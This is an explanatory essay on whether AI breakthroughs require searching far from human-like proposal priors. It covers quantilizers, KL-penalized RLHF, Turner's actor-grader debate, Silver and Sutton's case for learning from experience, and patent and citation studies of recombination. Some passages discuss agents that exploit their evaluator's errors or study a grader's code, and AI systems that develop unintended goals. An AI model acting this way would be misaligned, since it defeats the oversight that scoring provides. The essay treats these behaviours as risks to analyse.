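# Does Transformative Novelty Require Departing from Human-Like Proposals?

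## What a proposal prior is and why it matters how far a search strays from it

In artificial intelligence, a proposal prior is the probability distribution from which a search system draws candidate ideas, moves or plans before judging them. Many of the systems that now look for new mathematics, software or strategies contain a language model, which learns its prior from human writing and so tends to propose roughly what people would propose. Researchers disagree about how much this limits these systems. Some think that the largest advances lie among ideas people would hardly ever propose, and that developers who want those advances will need broader, less human-like search. Others think that nearly all advances recombine familiar material, which a human-like prior covers well. A middle view is that the advances combine familiar parts in ways people would be very unlikely to try. The disagreement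 matters for AI safety because whatever judges the candidates tends to make more and worse mistakes on those unlike the ones its designers had in mind.

Suppose a mathematician wants to prove an inequality. She gives the statement to a language model, which writes a thousand attempts in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. A proof checker accepts any attempt in which every step follows. The language model is the proposer and the checker is the evaluator. An evaluator is anything that scores candidates, so it could also be a simulator, a learned reward model (a network that predicts which outputs people will prefer), or the mathematician herself reading drafts. Because the model learned from textbooks, papers and forum posts, it has a human-like prior, and most of its attempts will start the way a graduate student's would, with induction or a convexity argument.

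A search can fail because its proposer never produces the right idea, which leaves even a perfect evaluator with nothing to accept. It can also fail because the evaluator is faulty, and then a better proposer may only create more chances for error. Lean's proof checker is almost never wrong, but a reward model that scores business plans is far less reliable.

### The price of an unlikely idea

A language model gives almost every string some probability, including a proof that nobody has ever written. It builds text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability above zero. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers often cut off the least likely tokens when they sample, which gives the distribution an edge, but they can remove it by changing a setting. The main difference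 between ideas is therefore how much sampling it would take to produce them, rather than whether they lie "inside the distribution".

Let p be the probability that a single attempt contains the idea the proof needs, summed over all the ways of writing it down. If the attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1/10,000, ten thousand attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, and reaching 95% takes about thirty thousand. The mathematician with her thousand attempts has a chance of just under 10%.

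At a cent per attempt, finding an idea with p = 10^-4 takes ten thousand draws on average and costs $100. Finding one with p = 10^-12 would cost $10 billion, so an idea can have a positive probability under the model and still be unaffordable to find. The cost of running the evaluator also counts, because every draw must be checked, and the same probability can therefore be affordable in one field but not in another. Checking a formal proof takes seconds of computer time, but if each candidate were a compound needing a $10,000 laboratory test, testing ten thousand of them would cost $100 million.

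The probabilities of successive moves also multiply, so if the proof needs five unusual moves, each with probability 1/100 given the moves before it, then p is 10^-10 and the search needs ten billion complete attempts on average. A search can avoid most of those attempts by checking each move as it goes or by repeatedly retraining on its partial successes. Improbability is convenient to measure on a logarithmic scale, where an idea with probability 1/10,000 measures 13.3 bits, or 9.2 nats with natural logarithms, and each further bit doubles the expected number of draws.

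### Three ways to leave a human-like prior

A developer can get less human-like proposals by drawing more samples, but this doesn't make the generator less human-like, because the distribution stays the same. Ten thousand samples reach further into its tail than a hundred, and the best one may surprise a specialist.

The developer can also shift the prior's weights towards unlikely candidates. The crudest method is to raise the temperature, the number that divides the model's log-probabilities before sampling. A temperature of 2 reduces odds of 10,000 to 1 between two options to 100 to 1. This makes every unlikely continuation more likely, and far more of them are nonsense than insight. Reinforcement learning is more selective because it raises the probability of whatever the evaluator scored well. An idea that appeared once in 10,000 attempts may come to appear in half of all attempts. But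 reinforcement learning cannot make an idea more likely if the idea never appears and no step towards it earns a reward.

The most radical change is to replace the generator with one that never saw human data, such as a program that mutates formulas at random or a game-playing system that starts from random moves and learns by playing itself. Such a generator still has a prior. A random formula generator typically favours short formulas over long ones, and it writes them in notation that people chose. But its prior favours different ideas from those favoured by a generator trained on human data. It needs few tries to produce some ideas that people would never propose, but a very large number to produce a great many that any student would.

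Much of the dispute comes from confusing these changes with one another. Someone who says that a language model cannot get beyond its training data may mean that no realistic sampling budget will reach ideas with a probability of 10^-12 under the model, which is probably true. Someone else may answer with a surprising machine-made proof that came from heavy sampling, or reinforcement learning, on top of a model trained on human text. Both can be right. Even if sampling is limited in this way, a generator without human data may not be necessary, and the proof leaves open whether one would have found more.

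### What "novel" can mean

An idea may be new in the sense that nobody has had it before. The product of almost any two long random numbers is new in this sense, and so is most office correspondence. An idea may also be improbable under human proposals, meaning that people now working in the field are unlikely to think of it (it has low cognitive availability). An idea can have either property without the other. A lemma that any specialist could prove in an afternoon is still new if nobody has proved it. A trick from a forgotten 1890 paper is old, but perhaps no living researcher would try it.

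An idea can also lie outside a field's existing concepts. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separates such ideas from others by dividing creativity into three kinds. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds out what the rules allow within a structured style of thinking, such as tonal harmony or Euclidean geometry. Transformational creativity changes one of those rules, allowing thoughts that the old style had no place for. Geometry without Euclid's parallel postulate is a standard example. It also shows that an idea can lie outside a field's existing concepts without being especially improbable. Few people in Europe were equipped to work on the question, yet Gauss, Bolyai and Lobachevsky all arrived at this geometry within a few decades of one another, working largely apart.

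A result or strategy has transformative novelty when it changes what a field, an industry or a state can do, whether it looked odd or ordinary beforehand. The shipping container is a steel box of standard size, yet it remade world trade. A page of random symbols is extremely improbable but changes nothing. How probable transformative ideas are under p is therefore an empirical question that no definition of creativity can settle.

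For safety, a candidate's improbability under the proposal prior matters more than its historical novelty. An evaluator's errors depend on how closely a candidate resembles the ones its designers built and tested it on, so the evaluator may correctly judge a plan that is historically new but of a familiar type.

### How selection presses on the evaluator

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate selects for both merit and error in the score, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Suppose that 100 plans are equally good, and that the evaluator's score for each has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of one point. The winner's score will then overstate its worth by about 2.5 points on average. With 10,000 plans, the overstatement grows to about 3.9 points. Adding more plans therefore increases the overstatement rather slowly, at least when errors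 follow this pattern. Moving further from human-like plans can increase it much more, because a reward model that learned from such plans had no chance to learn what is wrong with very different ones, and its errors on those may be far larger than a point.

The simplest such search is best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates from the prior, scores them, and keeps the best. The usual measure of how far this moves the output from the prior is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n−1)/n. To see why, suppose everything the prior can produce is ranked by score, with ties broken at random, and let u be the share of the prior's output that a given candidate beats. Under the prior, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1).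 The average logarithm of that density is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. The formula is exact if no two draws tie, and ties can only make the true divergence smaller.

For n = 100, this gives 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62 nats, or about 5.2 bits. For n = 10,000 it gives 8.21 nats, so a hundredfold increase in sampling adds only another 4.6 nats. These are modest numbers, but KL divergence is an average, so a rare disaster barely affects it. If selection raises the chance of a catastrophic plan from one in a million to one in ten thousand, that change alone adds less than a thousandth of a nat.

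Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits the ratio of probabilities itself. Taylor proposed it as a safer alternative to maximizing while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the danger of maximizing with a program whose only task is to win money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by the imperfect score, and draws at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the highest-scoring action. Discarding the rest multiplies the probability of each remaining action by 1/q, so if harm is never negative, expected harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

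Suppose the base distribution imitates human traders, and one in a million of the plans they would propose causes a crash that costs $10 billion. The expected damage is $10,000 per plan. If the plan is instead sampled from the top-scoring one percent (q = 1/100), the expected damage is at most $1 million and the chance of a crash is at most one in ten thousand, even if all the crash-causing plans are in that one percent. A maximizer choosing from the same plans would be certain to cause a crash if a crash-causing plan scored highest.

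The guarantee weakens in exact proportion to how far the quantilizer reaches into the tail. Suppose the brilliant plan is also one in a million. At q = 1/100, it comes up at most once in ten thousand draws. To choose it reliably, q has to shrink to about one in a million, but then the bound on the chance of a crash rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Best-of-n has the same limit, with n in place of 1/q, because it can only choose a candidate that appears among the n draws. All this is worst-case reasoning, and it doesn't apply when the evaluator is trustworthy. For example, a proof that a sound checker has accepted is safe to rely on, however exotic it is.

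One critic argued that a quantilizer is for practical purposes a perfect optimizer restricted to strategies it can specify in fewer than log2(1/q) bits (under seven bits for q = 1/100), and that researchers had already considered such restrictions on an AI's output and found them unsatisfactory. The assumption that harm cannot fall below zero may be a more serious problem. If an action's unmeasured effects can be enormously good or bad, the base distribution may look harmless on average only because the two cancel, and selecting among its actions can mean they no longer do. Plain imitation of people keeps its guarantee in that setting, but it produces human-quality thought at higher speed, which is of little use to anyone hoping for ideas that people would not have.

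Developers of language models have mostly used a softer kind of anchoring. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the training step maximizes the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model, measured as a KL divergence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explained that training needs something like this penalty because a language model trained only to maximize reward collapses into a degenerate distribution. With a penalty of strength β, the optimal model gives each text its original probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A text that began 10,000 times less probable than another then needs a reward 9.2β higher to become equally probable, so the human-like prior still counts, but a large enough reward can override it.

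This form of anchoring has become less common. The RLHF Book recounts that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning when a verifier, such as a proof checker, supplied the reward. Regularization has been returning as models use tools at scale, but it now limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples. That distribution changes as the model trains, so over a long run the newer constraint does little to keep the model near human-like proposals. Some alignment researchers would rather anchor the AI directly to people. They would have a person continue the AI's half-finished work, train a second model to imitate those continuations, and penalize the AI for departing from that model. This discourages actions that look anomalous to a human. The main objection is that the human becomes a bottleneck once the AI's ability exceeds theirs.

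### Turner's argument about planning against an evaluator

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner published a series of posts arguing against the idea that a safe AI could consist of an actor that searches for plans and a grader that scores them. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, a mother wants her child to work hard at school. She could make him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work, or about working hard itself. If he cares about her evaluation and is clever enough, he looks for the plan she would rate highest, so her evaluation has to hold up against every plan he can imagine. If he cares about working hard, he gains nothing from a plan that only fools her.

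Turner accepts the optimizer's curse, including the point that considering more options selects harder for upward errors, but he disputes its severity. Someone choosing between three research directions may pass over the best because he felt grumpy when he considered it, but the mistake isn't catastrophic. Turner thinks the plans he ordinarily considers carry only small upward errors. He expects an AI that values diamonds to have the same protection, since it can think about what to think about next. It would predict that studying a plan designed to deceive it leads to fewer diamonds, and so would not study that plan. Vivek Hebbar, whose comment Turner reproduces, described a related mechanism in which an agent considering whether to search widely and execute its own top-scoring plan can foresee that the search will turn up its evaluator's mistakes, and so will rate doing this poorly. Turner's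 rough code for a planner starts with a plan to do nothing, draws five modifications from a generative model, takes the first that leads to more predicted diamonds, and repeats.

Much of the safety in that design comes from the proposer, which rarely proposes anything that would expose the evaluator's worst errors. One commenter made this explicit by describing the planner as searching locally instead of globally, or as keeping its plans close to some starting distribution. The commenter added that this was not a demand for low impact, and that the AI should still search well enough to find clever and novel plans while avoiding extremes very far from where it began.

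Turner did not accept the commenter's description. He replied that he saw no distance measure that captured the idea naturally, and that an agent of his kind might well consider some startlingly impressive plans. If the commenter is right, safety depends on staying within some distance of the proposal prior, and a developer who wants plans from further out gives up some protection. In Turner's view, an agent can search far from the prior as long as its values guide the search. Another commenter suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that nobody updates, facing an enormous space of plans that includes very unconventional ones. The problem would then be the breadth of the search more than grading itself.

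Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the series that generating only two or three plans does not in itself make an AI safer, because it leaves open how the AI came up with them. He argued that a capable system's plans result from strong selection somewhere, and that if this selection is slightly off target, the results will be bad whether it came from an explicit grader or an instilled value. Shah also thought that a grader could be imperfect and still robust enough that the agent could not exploit its errors, and he read Turner's own code as a proposer optimizing against a grader.

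Turner answered that the proposer and the grader can't be swapped independently. Their different histories lead an animal-welfare activist and a businessman to think of different ideas, not just to score the same ideas differently. An agent rewarded in training for high grades will have learned to generate plans such as studying the grader's code, but Turner would be surprised if an agent that had learned to value diamonds did the same. Shah agreed about the histories but said that Turner's case for safety then depended on them, and that Turner had left them out.

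Shah's question is a problem for anyone who hopes that a search is safe because it is narrow. For a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text, one can at least answer that the few plans it proposes resemble what people have written. That answer no longer holds after heavy reinforcement learning, even if the system still considers only three plans at a time. Turner's reply also limits the division between proposer and evaluator, which fits a language model with a proof checker very well but a trained agent only roughly.

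Another commenter agreed that values usually steer people the way Turner describes, but argued that they don't when people are most strategically powerful. In the commenter's example, a child who moves to a tropical island and has to study alone, without his old routines, can make working hard an explicit goal and invent methods that none of his habits would have suggested. A reader replied that the child would choose and keep that goal only because of values he already had.

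## The case that breakthroughs require leaving human-like proposals

Some reinforcement learning researchers and some writers on AI risk have argued that AI will have to search beyond human-like ideas. The researchers want to build systems that learn for themselves, and expect those systems to surpass human knowledge. The writers on AI risk expect much the same, but think it could kill everyone.

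### Silver and Sutton's argument from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating people can make an AI competent at many things but probably can't take it past human ability in many important fields. Silver led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, Sutton argued in 2019 that the biggest leaps in AI came from machines with massive computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

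Silver and Sutton argue that existing human data can't capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond what people now understand. They add that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the data sources that could improve a strong model. A fixed method of generating synthetic data won't help for long, in their view, because the model will outgrow it. (Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have since called synthetic data "a big mistake", as Sequoia's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports.) Silver and Sutton propose that an agent act in an environment and learn from what happens, so that its data improve as the agent improves.

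Human raters can also limit what an agent learns. If an expert scores an agent's proposals before anybody has tried them, the agent can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues, even if it would have worked well. Silver and Sutton think this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They want rewards based on the consequences of an agent's actions. A person could provide such a reward by rating a cake after eating it, but not by judging the recipe. An agent looking for stronger materials could be rewarded according to tensile strength measured in a simulator.

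They also think human language is very unlikely to be the best medium for thought. A language model that writes notes to itself can in principle carry out any computation, but English may be a slow way to do it. A system that learned how to think from experience might use its own symbols, or continuous quantities that can't be translated into words. Better notation reduces the work needed to reach an answer, as long multiplication is easier in Arabic numerals than in Roman ones. So an idea that is very improbable in one medium could be easy to find in another.

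Silver and Sutton's main example comes from the history of physics. An agent trained on the reasoning and expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits living in things. An agent trained on those of 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics, and 50 years ago to quantum mechanics. Experts of each period would have marked that period's answer as correct, so more training of the same kind would only have entrenched it. People moved on from each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton write that an agent without such contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

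The example is better evidence for the value of experiments than for the value of non-human proposals. The physicists who replaced Newtonian mechanics were trained in it, and their proposal priors were entirely human. They succeeded because they had measurements that the old theory couldn't explain. Silver and Sutton come close to conceding this when they write that an agent's engagement with the world would mirror the process behind human scientific progress. The argument about raters has a similar gap, since a developer can replace the rater with a proof checker or a laboratory and still draw proposals from a human-like prior. But training against the new evaluator would shift that prior, and nothing in the reward would counteract the shift.

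Of these claims, the one about language is most directly about the proposer, and it has the least evidence. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind theorem prover that they say learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. But AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs.

Silver and Sutton would keep some human input. Users would set broad goals and report how satisfied they are, and language models might still help to choose actions. But they also call for methods of exploration that find behaviour "radically different from human priors". They acknowledge that agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene, and that agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret. They hope that the slowness of physical experiments will act as a brake. Silver has since founded Ineffable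 Intelligence. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, who invested in the company, describes a system that would learn without pre-training.

### The version from writing on AI risk

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* lists co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be lethal. He argues that the first developers to build AGI would have to use it for something powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example of the ability required is building nanotechnology. He thinks nobody could train an AI to do that by trial and error, because a million failed attempts would cost too much, so the AI would have to generalize far beyond the cases it trained on. It would also search options that people don't. In his view, an AI whose plans people could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than people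 in that field.

Yudkowsky doubts that imitation alone could produce such a system. He argues that words are only a trace of human thought, and that no dataset contains the rest. A system trained on words could become powerful if it contained something intelligent enough to predict what people would write next, but it would then no longer work by imitating human thought.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, explained why predicting a person can take more ability than being that person. Suppose a web page lists products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The page's writer only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factorize it. Similarly, scientists write the results section of a paper after observing the results, but a model has to predict them. Training on human text therefore keeps rewarding ability beyond the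 human level. Commenters disputed parts of his reasoning, and one noted that how close a particular network will get to the best possible score on a training task can't be inferred from that score.

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, worked through a more detailed case with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wrote up the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), which Soares reviewed. They asked whether an AI that imitated a human researcher could do important AI alignment research, and whether it would be safe. Karnofsky deliberately chose a simple, relatively safe training method. A developer starts with a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 and assumes that learning to predict text has given it the raw ability to do the research. The developer then uses about ten episodes of reinforcement learning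 to steer it towards acting exactly as one particular researcher would.

In their example, a researcher called Alice is working out what each neuron in a neural network does. The model first learns shallow patterns, such as that Alice starts on another neuron when she finishes one. A shallow imitator might get as far as analysing a thousand neurons the way a human team had analysed ten. But once Alice has decoded all the neurons, she must work out how they fit together, and the training data contain no example of anyone in that position.

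Soares thinks the model must then either produce work that looks like Alice's but leads nowhere, such as decoding the first neuron again, or have learned the habits that let Alice make progress. These include asking what she is really trying to achieve, building general understanding, keeping her options open and removing obstacles. Such habits help with almost any goal, which makes them dangerous in a system that may, while reflecting on its aims, arrive at goals its developers never intended. Soares was about 85% confident in this view.

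Soares reaches the same conclusion as Silver and Sutton by a quite different argument. They doubt that human data can take a system far enough. Soares grants, for the sake of argument, that a model trained on human text could do the research, but he denies that it would still be a harmless imitation of a person when it did.

### Where Karnofsky disagreed

Karnofsky found the danger plausible but much less likely. He could imagine a system that was "dumb in many ways" and not particularly reflective doing alignment research of almost any quality. His own understanding of creative intellectual work didn't include the moves that Soares considered essential. He also believed that several machine learning researchers had understood Soares's intuition and rejected it, although he stressed that he was far from confident about this.

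The other disagreement was about how hard it is to teach an AI to avoid obviously terrible actions, such as releasing a bioweapon, in situations unlike its training. Karnofsky thought a realistic amount of training might be enough. But he said that if he came to share Soares's view of research, he might expect an AI doing research to go so far outside its training that this safeguard would be much less likely to work. The more important question for him was therefore probably how far research has to stray from the familiar.

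Karnofsky and Soares also discussed what might change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if an AI trained roughly as chatbots were in 2023, and still silly in many ways, became the top contributor to a good alignment paper. By "good" he meant at about the 20th percentile of a list of papers and posts he named, and seriously engaged with the problem. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AIs were fairly often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable in alignment. Soares was less hopeful of a clear signal, because he thinks much of the alignment work that others consider promising is obviously hopeless.

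A commenter on Karnofsky's post thought that the slow part of research was finding useful, correct pieces of a model among exponentially many possibilities, and that replacing the wrong parts was relatively quick. The commenter took Soares to believe instead that progress is slow mainly because researchers have to notice that their models of a problem are wrong and abandon them. If the commenter is right, the probability that the proposer gives to the correct pieces matters most. Another commenter doubted that top scientists had done a huge amount of self-reflection and recommended ordinary incremental science as the default, especially for an AI.

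A later reviewer criticized Karnofsky more strongly, arguing that an accurate simulation of a researcher would also reproduce the reflection and ambition he hoped to do without. His plan therefore seemed to need a simulation inaccurate enough to be safe but accurate enough to be useful, and the reviewer wasn't sure one could exist. Even so, the reviewer thought neither side had a decisive case.

### The argument in numbered form

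The argument takes most of its premises about discovery from Silver and Sutton, and most of its premises about competition from Yudkowsky. The full argument follows.

1. New theorems, technologies and strategies do not appear in the record of what people have written and done.
2. A model that learned from this record, and that its developers keep close to it, gives many of the most valuable new ideas so little probability that nobody could afford to sample them. (Empirical.)
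3. Human raters undervalue many of the same ideas, so training on human judgements does not make them more likely. (Empirical.)
4. A broader and less human-like search can find enough of them at a bearable cost. (Empirical.)
5. Developers who find them gain an advantage large enough to outweigh, in their own eyes, the added risk. (Empirical.)
6. Some developers will take that advantage even if others hold back. (Empirical.)
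7. Therefore competitors will loosen the anchor.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition. Raters matter only where no proof checker or experiment can replace them, so the argument doesn't need premise 3 in mathematics.

The argument needs premise 4, which is easy to overlook. An idea that is very improbable under a human-like prior may be even more improbable under every alternative a developer could build, because a generator without human data must first rediscover much of what any student knows.

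Yudkowsky argues that building a weak system doesn't stop anyone else from building a strong one. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but building one does nothing about the rival who catches up six months later. Soares and Karnofsky agreed that if many developers were racing with a method that produced dangerous systems, the most careful might not deploy theirs, but some others would before long. These arguments are about powerful systems in general, and they give developers a reason to loosen the anchor only if anchored systems are weaker.

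### Whether an absent idea is an improbable one

The argument is weakest where it infers that an idea is improbable under a model because the idea is absent from the training data. There are nearly 10^24 pairs of twelve-digit numbers, far more than the number of words in any training set, so almost none of these pairs can have appeared in training as addition problems. A model that has learned to add will still add nearly all of them correctly.

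Soares and Yudkowsky accept something similar themselves. In *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that an AI could learn general reasoning skills from people and then use them faster and with fewer errors. Suppose a result takes forty steps, all of a familiar kind. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time will complete all forty about 1.5% of the time, while a system that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will do so about 96% of the time. People could have missed the result because nobody completed every step without a mistake.

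Silver and Sutton's example from physics is open to the same doubt. In 1900 Max Planck explained the spectrum of a glowing body by treating energy as if it came in discrete units. No earlier text contained his result, but Ludwig Boltzmann had divided energy into units in 1877 as a counting device, and Planck had new measurements that the accepted formula didn't fit. The probability of his step under a model trained on the physics of 1899 would depend heavily on whether the prompt included those measurements.

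Soares could reply that field-changing research is a long series of steps, and that the later ones use concepts that didn't exist when the work began. He told Karnofsky that by reflection he meant developing new concepts and starting to think in qualitatively new ways. Each such step takes the model further from what it learned to predict, and a handful could put the result out of reach of plain sampling. Rewarding partial progress would help, but each round of such training moves the model's proposals away from those it learned from human data. Silver and Sutton could fairly cite this as support for their view.

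A statistical reply is that many failed attempts at a famous open problem give us good reason to expect the missing idea to be improbable. Suppose a thousand mathematicians have each made a hundred serious, independent attempts on a problem, and all have failed. We can then be 95% confident that an attempt of that kind succeeds less than about three times in 100,000, and the same limit applies to a model that proposes what they would propose. But this is only an upper limit. At a cent per attempt, an idea right at the limit would cost about $330 to find, while one far below it might cost billions, and we can't tell from the mathematicians' failure which case we are in. We also can't infer much about questions that hardly anyone has worked on.

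Yudkowsky can instead grant that a model trained on human text might assign a high probability to a breakthrough, and argue that such a model must have become something other than an imitator. On this view the model would still be dangerous, but the argument about competition is weaker, because developers could get breakthroughs by training better predictors on human text. They would still have to get the model to produce them. An excellent predictor asked to continue Alice's notes would reproduce her mistakes along with her insights, because it learned to predict both. To get better research than Alice's, a developer would have to prompt the model for something she wouldn't write or train it on results, and either method would move its proposals away from hers.

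## The case that most novelty recombines what is already known

Human writing can contain all the parts of an invention without containing the invention itself. Felin and Singell, in *Technology*, trace the view of invention as recombination to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in 1939 that innovation "consists in carrying out new combinations". If most advances are recombinations, a model trained on human text already has the parts of many future ones. It would need to combine them and recognize the good results, but it might not have to propose anything that looks strange.

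In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), the economist W. Brian Arthur argued that every technology combines other technologies, each of which may itself be a combination, and that every new one can become part of later ones. But he also held that radically new technologies depend on people harnessing natural phenomena, as the inventors of magnetic resonance imaging did with the way atomic nuclei respond to radio waves. Combining known parts may suggest an experiment, but only running it can show the result. Arthur's theory is therefore compatible with Silver and Sutton's claim that an AI has to learn from the world, though it gives no reason to think the AI's proposals must be unlike ours.

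### Why ideas outrun tests

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, turned the theory into a model of economic growth in which researchers combine old ideas much as plant breeders cross varieties. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas. Doubling the number of ideas from 100 to 200 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900 and the number of triples from 161,700 to about 1.3 million.

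*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay by the economist Matt Clancy, works through an example in which ideas are combined in pairs and each useful pair becomes a new idea to combine. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing every pair of 100 ideas adds 49 new ones, and testing the new pairs that these make possible brings the total to about 210. Growth looks modest for several rounds, but the sixth round has 1.6 million untested pairs and the seventh has 153 million. If each test cost $1 million, the entire economic output of the United States in 2020 would have paid for only about 21 million. Once there are more pairs than anyone can afford to test, additional ideas make no difference to growth. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by our ability to generate them.

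This makes judgement the scarce input, and some of it happens before any testing. Clancy compares Weitzman's model with a later one by the economist Charles Jones, in which the quality of each combination is a random draw from a distribution such as the normal. If the best existing technology is one standard deviation above average, about one new combination in six improves on it. At five standard deviations, fewer than one in three million does. Jones still gets steady growth by assuming that sorting through the possibilities takes no resources and that people do research only on the promising ones. The mathematician Henri Poincaré similarly wrote, of his own work, that sterile combinations never come into the inventor's mind.

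A human-like prior helps separate useful combinations from pointless ones. People seldom write about pointless combinations, so a model that has learned from them seldom proposes any. Felin and Singell point out that even 50 components have more than a quadrillion possible combinations, which would take over two billion years to check at one a minute. They argue that inventors avoid such a search because they have theories about what might work. The Wright brothers, for example, did not try to fly with locomotives, ink pots and mustard seeds. A search that abandoned human ideas of what is plausible would have to look through all such combinations. But people have already tried many of the combinations they find plausible, so a larger share of the good ones left to discover may be ones they find implausible.

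### What patents and papers can show

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) measures how much invention is recombination, using United States patents granted between 1790 and 2010. Patent examiners give each patent one or more technology codes, which describe the features that make it novel. There are about 161,000 codes, some as specific as the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring and testing. Youn and colleagues treated each code as a component and each patent's set of codes as a combination.

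They found that 77% of the patents had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%. Until about 1870, codes and patents accumulated at similar rates. After that, new codes became much rarer, but new combinations appeared at a steady rate of about 60 for every 100 patents. The other 40 patents had the same set of codes as an earlier patent.

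Inventors also tended to combine related technologies. Some combinations recurred far more often than they would in a random search, and in about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes came from the same broad class. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, which Youn and colleagues call an undeniable breakthrough, had 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

This is good evidence that examiners can describe most inventions with existing codes. It is weaker evidence that the inventions contained no new concepts, because an examiner may file an unfamiliar idea under the nearest code. The patent office also reclassifies old patents when it creates a code, so a recent code may enter the data with the date of a much older patent. This probably exaggerates the slowdown after 1870, since some of today's new technologies won't have codes yet. The figures also count every patent equally, whether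 it covers the transistor or a better hinge, so they are weak evidence about transformative novelty.

In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million scientific papers to find out which combinations matter. They recorded which pairs of journals each paper cited. They then shuffled the citations, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same, to see how often each pair would occur by chance. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* far more often than chance would predict, and together with *Life Sciences* far less often.

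Uzzi and colleagues gave each paper two scores. The score of its median pair measured how conventional most of its references were, and the score of its 10th-percentile pair measured whether it also contained unusual combinations. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations after eight years. The hit rates per 100 papers were as follows.

| | Some unusual pairs | No unusual pairs |
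|---|---|---|
| More conventional than most papers | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Less conventional than most papers | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The papers that did best were very conventional apart from a few unusual pairs. Impact peaked among papers whose median conventionality score was higher than that of 85 to 95% of papers. This fits the recombination theory well, but most hits lacked this mixture. Only 6.7% of papers had it, so despite their high hit rate they accounted for only about one hit in eight.

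A pair of journals is also a crude substitute for a pair of ideas, since a paper can cite familiar journals and still make a strange argument. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although his new calculus had been important in reaching them. Other authors may hide their novelty in the same way to help readers follow them. Counting citations over eight years also favours ideas that other scientists could use at once.

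Failures matter too, and the evidence on them conflicts. In *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, Fleming (2001) measured a patent's usefulness by the number of later citations. Patents with unfamiliar components or combinations were less useful on average, but the usefulness of new combinations varied more, which made both failures and breakthroughs more likely. Suppose the value of familiar combinations is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and that of unfamiliar ones with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. The chance of a value above 20 is then about 1 in 3.5 million for a familiar combination and 1 in 740 for an unfamiliar one. A developer who can easily discard failures should prefer unfamiliar combinations, but familiar ones may be the better choice when each test is expensive.

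Fleming had also predicted that reusing familiar components would make results less variable, but he found that heavy reuse eventually made them more variable. AcaWiki's summary of his paper, *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, suggests that the most effective inventions may be very new combinations of familiar, frequently used components. Arts and Veugelers (2015), in *Technology familiarity, recombinant novelty, and breakthrough invention*, found support for this in 26 years of American biotechnology patents. Joining familiar components for the first time made breakthroughs more likely, as Fleming would expect, but it also raised average usefulness and reduced failures. Biotechnology may differ from other fields. All these patent studies omit ideas that nobody thought worth patenting, which probably include most of the failures.

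### Joining what no one person knows

If most novelty comes from recombination, language models have an advantage, because they have read about far more fields than any person has. The 251 fields in Uzzi and colleagues' database form 31,375 possible pairs. A scientist who knows three fields well can make three of those connections, but a model that has learned something about all 251 can in principle make any of them. Teams of people already seem to benefit from pooling what they know. Unusual journal pairs appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors and 36.1% of single-author papers.

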